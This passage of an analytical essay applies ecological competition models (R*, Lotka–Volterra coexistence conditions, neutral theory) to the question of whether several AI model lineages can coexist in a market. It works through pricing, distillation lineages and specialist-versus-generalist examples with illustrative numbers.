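Alibaba's QwQ models may be an example. Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview in November 2024, DeepSeek then released R1, and Alibaba released QwQ-32B in March 2025. When Rawat and colleagues compared the two QwQ models, R1 stood out as the most likely teacher of the later one, though they call this result preliminary. The same method ranked QwQ-32B-Preview and OpenAI's o1 near the top as possible teachers of R1, so behaviour may have passed between Alibaba's and DeepSeek's models in both directions.

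Lo and Zhao show that if the evaluation rewards the wrong behaviour, trying more variants only makes a lineage reach that behaviour sooner. Developers who relied on the same flawed test could therefore produce the same fault in models that share no weights.

### Five products, three lineages or one

The table lists five open-weight reasoning models from early 2025:

| Product | Developer | Source of its weights | Teacher |
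|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | None confirmed |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | DeepSeek | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek | Qwen2.5-32B | DeepSeek-R1 |
| s1.1-32B | An academic team | Qwen2.5-32B | DeepSeek-R1 |
| QwQ-32B | Alibaba | Qwen2.5-32B | Possibly DeepSeek-R1 |

A customer can choose among five products. Grouped by weights, they form three lineages: DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen. They also come from three developers, but grouping them by developer gives a different result, because DeepSeek's three models include one from each lineage. If QwQ-32B did learn from R1, all five belong to one behavioural lineage, made up of R1 and the models that learned from it.

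Each count is useful for a different question. A hidden flaw in the weights of Qwen2.5-32B could affect the last three products. If DeepSeek closed, the first three would lose their developer, although anyone with the files could still run them. A flawed pattern in R1's reasoning could have spread to all five.

A workable rule is to count systems as one lineage if they share the trait or failure at issue. For competitive exclusion, that trait is whatever gives the winner its advantage. If a company is winning because of its sales network, all of its systems count as one lineage, whereas if a training method is winning, the lineage includes every system trained that way, no matter how many companies use the method.

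## When does the most cost-efficient lineage win everything?

In the 1970s the ecologist David Tilman developed a theory that predicts which competitor wins when one resource limits them all. Each population has a minimum resource level at which it can just maintain its numbers, called R* (pronounced "R star"). The theory predicts that the population with the lowest R* will win, even if another grows faster, because it uses up the resource until too little is left for the others.

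The Lotka–Volterra equations leave out the resource. Hsu, Cheng and Hubbell (1981) point out in *Exploitative Competition of Microorganisms for Two Complementary Nutrients in Continuous Cultures* that ecologists usually had to estimate the coefficients α and β from populations that were already competing, which left little to predict. R* is measured on each species grown alone, so an experimenter can predict which species will win before growing them together.

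### Deriving R*

Let R be the amount of the resource that is still unused. A population multiplies slowly when R is low and faster when R is high, up to some maximum rate μ. A standard formula for this curve sets growth at μR/(K + R). Here K is the resource level at which growth reaches half its maximum, and it has nothing to do with the carrying capacities K₁ and K₂ in the Lotka–Volterra equations. The population also loses members at a rate m, through death or removal. Its numbers hold steady when growth equals loss:

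μR/(K + R) = m

Multiplying both sides by K + R gives μR = mK + mR, and solving for R gives

R* = mK/(μ − m)

If μ is no larger than m, the population dies out however much of the resource there is.

*Ecology theory disentangles microbial dichotomies* (Couso, Soler-Bistué and colleagues, 2023) applies the formula to a common trade-off among microbes, in which some grow fast when food is plentiful and others grow more slowly but cope better when it is scarce. Two imaginary lineages, both with m = 0.25, illustrate this trade-off. Lineage A has μ = 1 and K = 2, so its R* is 0.25 × 2/0.75, or 0.67. Lineage B has μ = 1.5 and K = 6, so its R* is 0.25 × 6/1.25, or 1.2.

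| Unused resource | Net growth rate of A | Net growth rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +0.66 | +0.90 |
| 6 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| 1.2 | +0.13 | 0 |
| 0.67 | 0 | −0.10 |

B grows faster at first. As both multiply, the level of unused resource falls, and below 6, A grows faster. At 1.2, B can only replace its losses, but A is still growing and pushes the level down further. A levels off at 0.67, where B keeps shrinking until it is gone. A richer supply would not keep B from disappearing, because A would multiply until the level was back at 0.67.

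B could survive at a higher loss rate, though. At m = 0.75 both lineages have an R* of 6, and at m = 0.9 A's R* is 18 while B's is 9. For AI lineages, m is roughly the rate at which operators shut down instances or customers leave. So in a market where customers replace their models every few months, fast growth may matter more than cost efficiency, and this could reverse once customers switch less often.

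The cleanest tests of the one-resource case used bacteria. Hsu (1993), in *Models in Microbial Ecology and Related Problems*, summarises experiments by Hansen and Hubbell, who grew pairs of strains in a chemostat, a vessel with a steady inflow of nutrient and an equal outflow. They first measured each strain alone on the limiting nutrient, tryptophan. In two experiments, the strain with the lower break-even level won despite starting from a much smaller population. In a third, they added enough antibiotic to make the two levels nearly equal, and both strains were still present when the experiment ended after 120 hours, which is too short to tell coexistence from very slow exclusion.

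Ecologists have disagreed about how well the rule holds more widely. In 2005, Miller and colleagues counted eight experimental papers for it and five against. Wilson, Spijkerman and Huisman (2007), in *Is There Really Insufficient Support for Tilman's R\* Concept?*, reviewed the same 13 papers and concluded that 12 supported the prediction and the other was not a proper test. Their case is strongest for bacteria and plankton, which experimenters can keep under steady conditions with one limiting resource. Hintze's tiny language models competed under similar conditions, each with the same computation budget.

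### From a resource level to a price

Paid work may be the scarcest resource for a commercial AI lineage. Suppose many customers want the same kind of task done, and operators start more instances whenever the price per task exceeds their costs. As instances multiply, the price falls, much as the concentration of unused nutrient in a chemostat falls as cells multiply. The counterpart of R* is the price at which a lineage just covers its compute costs.

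If one attempt costs c and succeeds with probability q, a correct result takes 1/q attempts on average, so the break-even price is c/q. Erol, El and colleagues (2025) define the same ratio for language models in *Cost-of-Pass*. The ratio is infinite for a model that can never do the task. They calculate it from the prices users pay, so it equals the break-even price only when sellers charge what the compute costs them.

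Their results also show why a lineage has no single R*. They assumed that a buyer hires a human expert wherever that is cheaper. Under that assumption, a correct two-digit sum cost $0.000048 with Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B and about 400 times as much with OpenAI's reasoning model o1. On problems from a hard mathematics contest, the average cost was $15.33 with the small model and $2.85 with o1. A lineage can win everything on price only if it is cheapest at every task or has a cheap model for each kind of task.

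The formula c/q also assumes that the buyer can recognise a wrong answer for free and try again. A model that costs 2 cents per attempt and succeeds half the time has a break-even price of 4 cents per correct answer, while one that costs 5 cents and succeeds 95% of the time has a break-even price of about 5.3 cents. If checking each answer costs another 2 cents, the buyer pays 8 cents per correct answer with the first model and about 7.4 with the second, so the second becomes cheaper. For a medical diagnosis, the buyer may not be able to check the answer at all, and will insist on a minimum quality instead.

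List prices are a poor guide to which providers meet such a minimum. Several companies often run the same open-weight model, and *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) compares their prices and results. The correlation between price and accuracy was only 0.05, though more expensive providers tended to respond faster. Some cheap providers were as good as the expensive ones and others fell short, so the cheapest option was sometimes one the buyer should have ruled out.

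A second difference from the chemostat is that sellers set prices, whereas bacteria can't choose to leave food uneaten. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) models a platform where providers compete for a user's task. Nearly all the queries go to the cheapest provider that meets the user's standard, much as in competitive exclusion. But the winner only has to undercut the runner-up, so its margin approaches the gap between its own cost and the second-lowest cost among qualified providers. If the runner-up is much less efficient, the price stays well above the winner's break-even level.

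Exclusion is therefore less final in a market than in a lake. Lineage A holds the resource at 0.67 whether or not B is present, but a company whose last rival has left can raise its price. If it does, someone may find it worthwhile to load the rival's weights again. Falling prices are also weak evidence of falling costs, because sellers may be accepting lower margins. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that competition drove the fall in prices more than technology did after a turning point in May 2024.

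A less efficient lineage can displace a more efficient one if investors cover only the former's losses, because it can then sell below its own break-even price. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* takes the flat price per token that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google charge developers as a sign that they put adoption and growth before short-term profit. In ecological terms, the subsidised lineage has a food source that its rival lacks, until investors stop covering its losses.

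The amount of paid work isn't fixed either, because customers buy more when prices fall. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a 1% price cut raises the number of tokens bought by slightly more than 1%. If the figure were 1.1%, halving the price would increase total spending by only 7%. The estimate may be too high for the market as a whole, since it comes from price differences between providers of the same model, and some of those buyers were just switching providers. Larger demand delays the fall in the losing lineage's numbers but doesn't change which lineage has the lowest R*.

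A more serious problem for the analogy is that buyers don't treat all tokens as the same resource. Demirer and colleagues found that open-source models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, yet consistently supplied under 30% of the tokens on the marketplace OpenRouter. In a chemostat, a lineage with a tenfold advantage in efficiency would displace its competitors. The cheaper models didn't displace the closed ones, so either the benchmarks miss something that customers pay for, or something other than price determines which models they choose.

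One such factor is which lineage reaches the customer first. In the model from *Coexistence under hierarchical resource exploitation* (2019), two species can live on one resource if the one with the higher R* has earlier access to it and the one with the lower R* lives on what is left. An AI assistant built into an office program could survive in the same way, because it handles many tasks before the customer considers a cheaper rival.

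### Two limiting resources

In *Resource Competition between Plankton Algae*, Tilman (1977) described 76 long-running trials in which two diatoms, *Asterionella formosa* and *Cyclotella meneghiniana*, grew together. Diatoms are single-celled algae that need both phosphate and silicate. *Asterionella* won when phosphate limited both species, and *Cyclotella* won when silicate limited both. They coexisted stably when each was limited by a different nutrient. Tilman's theory of resource competition also explained almost 75% of the variation in their relative abundance along a natural gradient of the two nutrients in Lake Michigan.

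Hsu and colleagues worked out the relevant quantities from Tilman's measurements at a loss rate of 0.5 a day:

| | *Asterionella* | *Cyclotella* |
|---|---|---|
| R* for phosphate (micromoles per litre) | 0.025 | 0.417 |
| R* for silicate (micromoles per litre) | 3.28 | 0.90 |
| Silicate used per unit of phosphate | 87 | 6.2 |

*Asterionella* can live on very little phosphate but needs plenty of silicate. Where it coexists with *Cyclotella*, it runs short of silicate first, and it uses more silicate relative to phosphate than *Cyclotella* does. As it becomes common, it therefore slows its own growth more than its rival's. *Cyclotella* does the same with phosphate, so either species can recover when it is rare.

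Coexistence also requires the nutrient supply to lie in the right range. For each nutrient, Hsu and colleagues take the amount flowing in and subtract the amount that remains in the water when the two species are in balance. The ratio of the silicate result to the phosphate result must fall between the ratios in which the two species use these nutrients, 6.2 and 87. With 100 units of silicate and 10 of phosphate flowing in, the ratio is (100 − 3.28)/(10 − 0.417), or about 10, which is within the range. Above 87, phosphate limits both species and *Asterionella* wins, while below 6.2, silicate limits both and *Cyclotella* wins. A species with the lower R* for both nutrients would win at any ratio that lets it survive.

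If each species instead used more of the nutrient that limits its rival, the outcome would depend on which was established first. Tilman's diatoms would have to use nutrients very differently for this to happen, but one can imagine it among AI developers. Suppose one developer can outbid others for chips and runs designs that need a lot of them, while another has the cheapest electricity and runs designs that use a lot of it. Each uses up the resource that the other is shortest of, so neither could enter a market that the other already filled.

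Running a language model uses two resources: arithmetic and memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from memory. *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (McDougall and Sankaralingam, 2026) bases its cost model on the fact that arithmetic speed limits how fast a chip reads a prompt, while memory bandwidth limits how fast it writes the answer. A lineage that mostly reads long documents would therefore need more arithmetic, and one that writes long chains of reasoning would need more bandwidth.

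Suppose a data centre has 100 units of arithmetic and 100 of bandwidth, and rents them to the highest bidder. Each instance of lineage X, the reader, uses three units of arithmetic and one of bandwidth. Each instance of lineage Y, the writer, uses one unit of arithmetic and three of bandwidth, and earns the same as an instance of X. If X is alone, 33 instances use up the arithmetic and leave 67 units of bandwidth idle. Y can still enter, because it needs only a third as much arithmetic per instance and can outbid X for it. X can likewise enter a data centre full of Y, because it needs only a third as much bandwidth per instance. The two settle at 25 instances each. But if the centre had 400 units of arithmetic and 100 of bandwidth, bandwidth would limit both lineages, and X would exclude Y because it uses less bandwidth per instance.

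This makes coexistence possible but not secure. A lake has no way to increase its own silicate supply, but the owner of a data centre can buy chips with more bandwidth and shift the ratio until one lineage loses its place. One lineage could also fill both niches. McDougall and Sankaralingam calculate that a seller who offers a fast and a slow hardware tier earns 26–66% more profit than with the best single tier, so one company has a good reason to serve both kinds of customer.

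Growth in supply can also change which resource is scarce. In a model of two nutrients and light, Brauer, Stomp and Huisman (2012) found that adding nutrients shifts competition to light, and the species best at capturing light then overshadow the others. If chips became plentiful and electricity didn't, the advantage would similarly shift from lineages that do the most work per chip to those that do the most per kilowatt-hour.

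When more than two species compete, the number that can coexist still can't exceed the number of limiting resources. Couso and colleagues add that each species must use more of the resource that most limits it. Bacteria can feed on at least 107 known carbon sources, which leaves room for many species. If different kinds of paid task count as different resources, there may be room for many AI lineages too. Tasks are more like carbon sources than like phosphate and silicate, though, because a diatom needs both of those nutrients, while a lineage that loses its programming customers can earn its income from translation.

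### When revenue lowers the leader's R*

R* theory treats μ, K and m as fixed traits, but an AI developer can spend revenue on research that makes its next model cheaper to run. The cheaper model attracts more customers, whose payments fund more research. This feedback, which economists call increasing returns, could let a lineage with a small lead exclude a rival, even one that began with the same costs.

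Rivals can also copy what the leader has learned, which works the other way. A simple invented model shows what decides between the two forces. Let x be the natural logarithm of the rival's break-even price divided by the leader's, so that x = 0 is a tie, and let s₁ and s₂ be the leader's and the rival's shares of revenue. Then suppose

dx/dt = r(s₁ − s₂) − vx

where r measures how much cost reduction revenue buys and v how fast the rival closes the gap by imitation. If every customer goes to the cheapest seller, as strict R* theory implies, s₁ − s₂ equals 1 and the gap settles at x = r/v. Imitation then keeps the lead from widening forever, but the leader still has all the revenue.

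If customers respond less sharply, the leader's share can be modeled as 1/(1 + e^(−kx)). With k = 4, a lineage that is 10% cheaper gets about 60% of the revenue. Near a tie, s₁ − s₂ is about kx/2, so a small lead grows if rk/2 is greater than v and fades if it is smaller. If r is 0.5 a year, the costs of a lineage with all the revenue fall 39% a year relative to those of a lineage with none. If v is also 0.5, the leader ends up with 98% of the revenue, and the rival's break-even price is 2.6 times the leader's. If v is 1.5, the two return to equal shares.

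Better hardware that everyone can buy doesn't appear in this equation, because it lowers both costs by the same factor. But it does lower k, by reducing what customers save when they switch. If two lineages charge 10 and 8 cents per task and new chips make both ten times cheaper, the second is still 20% cheaper, but switching to it saves 0.2 cents per task instead of 2, and many customers won't bother.

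In practice, imitation seems to be fast, at least for abilities that already exist. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, it attributes the largest part of that fall, about 3-fold a year, to better algorithms. That figure comes from open-weight models, whose improvements any competitor can study or reuse. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* attributes a 63-fold gap in training costs between American and Chinese developers to model design rather than cheaper inputs, and rivals can copy a design.

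Gundlach and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are a few months to a year behind the best closed ones. If costs fell as fast as prices did, a rival's costs would be 1.5 to 1.8 times the leader's if it were three months behind, and 5 to 10 times the leader's if it were a year behind. A rival with a short lag may survive where customers have other reasons to stay, but one a year behind would find it very hard to survive on price alone.

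Increasing returns are probably strongest for tasks that only the newest models can do. Until someone catches up, every rival's break-even price for them is infinite and the leader collects all the revenue. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, so a developer without large revenue or patient investors may drop out of the market for these tasks even if it remains competitive elsewhere.

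So far no leader on OpenRouter has pulled away in this way. Demirer and colleagues report that the top model usually held its place for only a few months, and that Anthropic, Google and xAI each led at some point in 2025. But these companies did not depend on OpenRouter sales to pay for research. Google had its advertising business, and the other two had investors willing to fund large losses. This money lets a developer that is behind keep spending as if it were ahead, so its research depends less on its revenue. If investors stopped funding developers that are behind, a lead in sales would matter much more.

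## How different must lineages be to coexist?

An AI lineage that loses most direct contests with a rival can still survive if the two compete for only part of the available work. The further behind the weaker lineage is, the smaller that part must be. Peter Chesson combined these two considerations in what ecologists now call modern coexistence theory, which he reviewed in *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* (2000).

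The theory divides the causes of coexistence into stabilizing and equalizing mechanisms. Stabilizing mechanisms make each competitor limit itself more than it limits its rivals, for example because each depends on a different resource. Equalizing mechanisms reduce the gap in average competitive ability, called the fitness difference. Only stabilizing mechanisms let a rare competitor recover, but they can be weaker and still maintain coexistence when the fitness difference is smaller.

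*A niche for neutrality* (Adler, HilleRisLambers and Levine, 2007) shows how to distinguish stabilization from fitness differences on a graph of a competitor's growth per individual against its share of the community. Stabilization makes the line slope downwards, a pattern called negative frequency dependence. Without stabilization, the line is flat, and its height above or below zero reflects the fitness difference.

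### The coexistence inequality

The theory uses a form of the Lotka–Volterra equations in which αᵢⱼ is the fraction by which one unit of lineage j reduces the growth of lineage i:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (1 − α₁₁N₁ − α₁₂N₂)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (1 − α₂₁N₁ − α₂₂N₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the growth rates when there is plenty of room. The coefficients α₁₁ and α₂₂ measure how strongly each lineage limits itself, while α₁₂ and α₂₁ measure how strongly its rival limits it. Two quantities summarise all four coefficients:

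ρ = √(α₁₂α₂₁ / α₁₁α₂₂)

κ₁/κ₂ = √(α₂₁α₂₂ / α₁₂α₁₁)

The first, niche overlap, is 0 if at least one of the lineages has no effect on the other, and 1 if, on average, they limit each other as strongly as they limit themselves. The second, the fitness ratio, has the two coefficients for harm to lineage 2 on top and the two for harm to lineage 1 on the bottom, so it is above 1 when crowding hurts lineage 2 more.

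*On the Consequences of the Interdependence of Stabilizing and Equalizing Mechanisms* (Song, Barabás and Saavedra, 2019) derives the condition for coexistence from the invasion test. When lineage 1 is established at N₁ = 1/α₁₁, a rare lineage 2 grows at the rate r₂(1 − α₂₁/α₁₁), which is positive only if α₂₁ is smaller than α₁₁. Likewise, lineage 1 can invade only if α₁₂ is smaller than α₂₂.

Multiplying ρ by κ₁/κ₂ gives exactly α₂₁/α₁₁, and dividing ρ by κ₁/κ₂ gives α₁₂/α₂₂. Both results must be below 1, which means that

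ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ

Lineage 2 cannot invade if the ratio is above 1/ρ, and lineage 1 cannot invade if it is below ρ. The growth rates r₁ and r₂ do not appear in the condition, so "fitness" here does not mean how fast a lineage multiplies. *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory* (Johnson and Hastings, 2022) calls the word misleading for this reason and prefers "competitive advantage".

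Two hypothetical pairs of lineages show how much the overlap matters. In both pairs, each lineage limits its own growth with a strength of 1, so its population would level off at 1 if it were alone.

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| α₁₂ (effect of lineage 2 on lineage 1) | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| α₂₁ (effect of lineage 1 on lineage 2) | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| Niche overlap ρ | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Fitness ratio κ₁/κ₂ | 1.15 | 1.16 |
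| Ratios that allow coexistence | 0.69 to 1.44 | 0.95 to 1.05 |
| Growth of lineage 2 when rare | +0.20 r₂ | −0.10 r₂ |
| Final size of lineage 1 | 0.77 | 1 |
| Final size of lineage 2 | 0.38 | 0 |

Lineage 1 is about 15% stronger in both pairs. Lineage 2 survives in the first pair because much of its work is work that lineage 1 cannot take. It does not survive in the second, where the two lineages compete for nearly all of its work.

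### No fixed limit to similarity

Ecologists once hoped to find a universal minimum difference between coexisting species, but later research overturned the idea of a single limit. G. Evelyn Hutchinson suggested in 1959 that closely related species living together differ by a factor of about 1.3 in some bodily measurement, and in 1967 Robert MacArthur and Richard Levins introduced the term "limiting similarity".

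The inequality sets no single limit on overlap, because the limit depends on the lineages' relative strength. If lineage 1 is stronger, lineage 2 survives only if ρ is below κ₂/κ₁. The overlap must be below 0.99 if lineage 1 has a 1% advantage, below 0.5 if it is twice as strong, and below 0.1 if it is ten times as strong.

In Gause's tubes, *P. aurelia* had a fitness advantage of only about 4%, all of it from the daily removal. *P. caudatum* would have survived if the overlap had been below about 0.96, but his estimates give an overlap of 1.00.

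Adler and colleagues illustrate the same balance with a model of two annual plants. In one example, one species leaves 11.9 offspring per plant without crowding and the other leaves 8.1, and each competes with the other only 55% as strongly as with itself. The weaker species then grows by about 16% a year when it is rare. If the numbers are 12.8 and 7.2 instead, it shrinks by about 4% a year. With no stabilization, it is excluded even if the numbers are 10.2 and 9.8.

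In a laboratory experiment, the fitness difference between two species affected their coexistence more than the niche difference did. *Species interactions constrain adaptation and preserve ecological stability* describes invasion tests between strains of baker's yeast and the bacterium *L. plantarum*, in which the strength of coexistence was the rate at which the weaker species invaded. The fitness difference, measured as the ratio of the populations each species reached alone, accounted for 48% of the variation in that rate, and the niche difference accounted for 8.5%. For two AI lineages that already serve somewhat different customers, a widening performance gap could likewise threaten coexistence more than a loss of distinctiveness.

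It is hard to change either the overlap or the fitness ratio without changing the other. In the second pair above, suppose lineage 2 moves into work that its rival does less well, which lowers α₂₁ from 1.10 to 0.80. The overlap falls to 0.81, and the fitness ratio falls to 0.99. Song and colleagues show that the two quantities are nearly always linked when competitors share resources, and that the direction of the change depends on details of the resources. Johnson and Hastings reply that ecologists have long known this and that two interdependent quantities can both be useful.

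The entanglement limits what one can conclude from the inequality. Under the inequality, two lineages can be arbitrarily similar and still coexist if their fitness ratio is close enough to 1. Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump (2018), in *Chesson's coexistence theory*, warn against treating the theory as proof that arbitrarily similar species can coexist stably. A change that makes two lineages more alike may also disrupt the nearly equal fitness they need to coexist.

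### Why close benchmark scores do not protect a lineage

Suppose lineage A scores 90 on legal work and 70 on programming, while lineage B scores 70 and 90. For an employer who buys one model for the whole office and cares equally about both kinds of work, each lineage averages 80. Their strengths and weaknesses cancel out, which equalizes the lineages. But if A loses half its customers, both averages are still 80 for the next employer, so being rare doesn't make it easier for A to gain customers.

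Now suppose employers choose a model for each task, sending legal work to A and programming to B. If A becomes rare, there is more legal work than its remaining instances can do, and employers will pay more for them. If A becomes common, its instances compete with each other for the same legal work. The scores are the same as before, but the difference between the lineages now stabilizes their coexistence.

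An average score is therefore weak evidence of whether coexistence is stable. If two lineages are equally good at everything and serve the same customers, nothing helps either recover from a run of bad luck. *The dimensionality of plant–plant competition* notes that chance alone can eventually remove all but one species from a finite community without niche differences. Exact equality is also unlikely to last. *Different but equal* argues that trade-offs that cancel out perfectly are improbable and fragile.

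Imitation can even make a weaker lineage's position worse. In the first pair above, the overlap is 0.69 and lineage 2 survives a 15% disadvantage. Suppose its developer copies the leader, which cuts the disadvantage to 5% but makes the products so similar that the overlap rises to 0.97. Lineage 2 can then survive a disadvantage of at most about 3%, so the leader displaces it, even though benchmark scores would show only that the gap had narrowed.

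### Which differences help a rare lineage?

A researcher can test whether a difference stabilizes two lineages by keeping their abilities fixed and letting one shrink to a tiny share of the market. The difference is stabilizing if each of that lineage's remaining instances then finds more paid work than before, and not otherwise.

A specialised skill can help a lineage coexist with others if customers choose models task by task and the supply of tasks that need the skill is limited. Exclusive data can work the same way, for example if only one lineage has learned to read a hospital network's old records. Data that improve a model at everything only make it more competitive overall. If a lineage also learns from its customers' use, the most common lineage gets the most data, so being rare becomes a disadvantage.

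Modalities, such as text, sound and video, can separate lineages almost completely. A lineage that makes only videos takes hardly any work from one that only writes. But a single release can end this separation by enabling the writing lineage to make videos too. The video lineage then has to make better or cheaper videos, or find customers its rival serves badly.

Demand for a second opinion is a stabilizer of a different kind, because a lineage can benefit from it without being best at anything. Suppose customers check 5% of answers with another lineage, and that only two lineages exist. If lineage 2 gives the first answer to a share p of tasks, the number of answers it gives per 100 tasks is

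100p + 5(1 − p)

Even if nobody asks lineage 2 first, it still gives five of every 105 answers by checking its rival's. As its share of first answers falls, there are more answers from its rival to check and fewer instances of lineage 2 to check them. The checks are worth paying for only if the two lineages make different mistakes, and two models distilled from the same teacher might make the same ones. Any third lineage whose mistakes differ from the rival's could also take over the checking.

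A buyer creates a similar floor by reserving a tenth of its spending for a second supplier, in case the first fails or raises its prices. This protects a second company but not necessarily a second lineage, because both suppliers may run the same open-weight model. The buyer may also drop the reserve if the second supplier falls too far behind. Customers who already use several models could provide this floor too, but only if they keep paying for the weaker ones.

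A low price usually only equalizes competitors. If a less accurate model costs less and both models are sold to the same customers, the discount makes up for the errors equally well at any market share. Price stabilizes competitors when some customers always put cost first and others always put accuracy first, because each lineage then has its own limited group of customers. Changing conditions can also stabilize competitors, through what ecologists call the storage effect.

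### One general model or several specialists?

Niches based on skill would vanish if one general model did every kind of work best, and there are serious reasons to expect this. A general model can draft a contract, translate it and write the program that files it, so a customer needs only one supplier. Its developer can spread the cost of training over all these uses, and what the model learns from one kind of work may help it with another.

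The main reply is that a smaller specialised model can do a simple task more cheaply than a general model, which may use a lot of computation on abilities the task doesn't need. But the savings have to cover the cost of building the specialist. If it cost $1 million to build and saves 2 cents per task, it needs 50 million tasks to break even. If better chips cut the saving to 0.2 cents, it needs 500 million. It also has to do those tasks before the next general model catches up. Specialists should therefore last longest in large, stable markets, or where general models are slow to acquire the skill.

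Extending the Lotka–Volterra equations to three lineages shows how much stronger a generalist has to be. Suppose two specialists would each level off at 1 unit if alone. Their work is mostly separate, so each unit of one takes up 0.2 units of the other's room. Each unit of the generalist takes up 0.7 units of each specialist's room, and each unit of a specialist takes up 0.7 units of the generalist's.

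| Size the generalist would reach alone | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 1.17 | The two specialists displace the generalist |
| 1.17 to 1.43 | All three persist |
| Above 1.43 | The generalist displaces both specialists |

To win, a generalist must be able to support a population 43% larger than either specialist could; being able to do everything is not enough. At a size between 1 and 1.17, the generalist could coexist with either specialist alone, but the two together leave it too little work to survive.

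Li (2026) argues in *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* that competition itself produces specialists. Eight simple learning programs started out identical and competed to make forecasts in six fields, including weather, air quality and cryptocurrency. Each field had four to six kinds of conditions, such as clear or rainy weather, and five forecasting methods that suited different conditions. In each of 500 rounds, all eight programs picked a method, but only the one with the best forecast learned from the result. So a program that won in the rain became more likely to use the same method the next time it rained.

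Li measured specialisation on a scale from 0, for a program with no preference among the conditions, to 1, for a program that preferred only one. A program with 70% of its preference on one of four conditions and 10% on each of the others would score about 0.32. Programs averaged 0.33 without any added reward for specialising, and 0.75 with a bonus for winning in a preferred condition. Programs that chose methods at random averaged 0.13.

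The score without the bonus is weaker evidence of a division of labour than it looks, because under those rules a program's preference has no effect on what it does and only records where it has won. The scale also rates each program separately, so eight programs that all preferred rain would score as highly as eight that divided up the weather. The main experiments, which included the bonus, provide better evidence. On average, 87% of the available methods were used heavily by at least one program, and the mixed group forecast 26.5% better than a group in which every program used the single best method.

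The experiment does not settle whether specialists can survive beside a generalist. Li never removed a program, however badly it did, and never tested whether a specialist that had nearly disappeared would recover. The comparison also left out a program that always switched to the best method for the current conditions, which is what a good general model would do. Li also appeals to the No Free Lunch theorem, under which no learning method is best on average over all possible problems. But customers bring only a small fraction of those problems, and one lineage could be best at every problem they bring.

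### Beyond two competitors

Three lineages may be unable to coexist even if every pair satisfies the coexistence inequality. This happens in the three-lineage example when the generalist would reach a size of 1 on its own. Johnson and Hastings say that no equally simple inequality exists for three or more species, and Barabás and colleagues say that the theory usually cannot handle large communities. With 20 AI lineages, one could calculate ρ for all 190 pairs and still not know how many lineages would survive.

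The invasion test does not fully solve this, because in large communities a species can pass it and still die out. Song and colleagues add that a species may persist in a community that it could not enter from low numbers. The test can also fail with only two competitors. In Stevenson's simulations with summers and winters, a fast and a slow breeder could persist together in a narrow range of conditions. But when the fast breeder started alone in large numbers, it used up so much food that it did not survive the first winter, so there was no established population for the slow breeder to invade.

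The coefficients are also hard to measure. Johnson and Hastings complain that most field studies use only the best estimate of each coefficient and ignore its uncertainty. In the second pair above, lineage 2 dies out because α₂₁ is 1.10, but if the true value could be anywhere from 0.95 to 1.25, the outcome is unknown. For AI lineages, long outages or bans might provide an estimate. If a country blocks lineage 1 and lineage 2 eventually gains 70% as many instances there as lineage 1 lost, then each instance of lineage 1 had been taking up about 0.7 of a place that lineage 2 could have filled. A short outage would be less informative, since many customers would just wait.

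Even good estimates may not stay valid for long. Dipu, Shamil and Chowdhury (2026), in *Neural Succession*, looked for ecological coefficients inside a single neural network. They trained an image classifier on one task and then on another, which usually made it forget part of the first. They treated the network's features, the internal signals it computes from an image, as the competitors, and set the criteria for success before running the tests.

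Competition coefficients for the features did not predict how much the network forgot. Lotka–Volterra equations with fixed coefficients did worse than simpler formulas in all 60 cases, and none of the 330 short stretches of training had stable coefficients. The researchers could identify a counterpart of R* for only 1.9% of the candidates they examined.

A cruder measure worked much better. Before training the network on the second task, Dipu and colleagues scored how well its existing features supported that task. Across 20 ordered pairs of tasks, higher scores went with less forgetting, with an absolute correlation of 0.72. The network kept most of its skill at the first task only in the three pairs with the highest scores. Similar tasks coexisted best, which is the opposite of what niche overlap would suggest, presumably because two tasks can use the same feature without using it up.

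These results show that equations that work for microbes can fail in another system that looks competitive. The equations may still work for AI lineages in a market, since customers' money does get used up. Anyone who fits coefficients to AI lineages should check whether the coefficients also predict a later period, because a single new release can change what a lineage does, what it costs and which rivals it takes work from.

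## Can nearly identical lineages persist side by side by chance?

When two equally good lineages serve the same customers, neither has an advantage that would drive the other out. Their shares change only by chance, a process called drift. How long both survive depends mainly on how many customers choose independently.

### Hubbell's neutral theory

In 2001 the ecologist Stephen Hubbell argued that drift could explain much of the diversity of tropical forests. His neutral theory assumes that every tree has the same chance of dying and of reproducing, whatever its species. Matthews and Whittaker (2014) point out in *Neutral theory and the species abundance distribution* that species can still differ under the theory, as long as the differences don't affect their numbers.

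The forest is always full, so a new tree can grow only where an old one has died. Usually the new tree is the offspring of a tree picked at random, but with a small probability ν it belongs to a new species. Drift removes species and new ones arrive, so the number of species settles near a steady level while the species present keep changing. For a forest of J trees in which each generation replaces the last all at once, diversity depends only on θ = 2Jν. The theory predicts a few very common species and many rare ones. A small plot also receives seedlings from the wider forest, and without them a single species would eventually fill it.

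Hubbell compared this prediction with a count of every tree and shrub more than a centimetre thick on 50 hectares of Barro Colorado Island in Panama. The predicted curve fitted well, even for rare species, whose number the usual lognormal curve tended to underestimate. The good fit was puzzling because, as *Ecological Equivalence* remarks, no ecologist believes that species are really equivalent, and Hubbell didn't either.

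The fit turned out to be weak evidence. Hubbell had judged it by eye, and when McGill and colleagues compared the two curves on nine measures, the lognormal did better on eight. Tilman later produced similar curves with a model in which species divide up resources but chance also plays a part. *Cross-scale neutral ecology and the maintenance of biodiversity* (O'Dwyer and Cornell, 2018) found that the version of the neutral model that fits tropical forests regionally is incompatible with the one that fits them locally.

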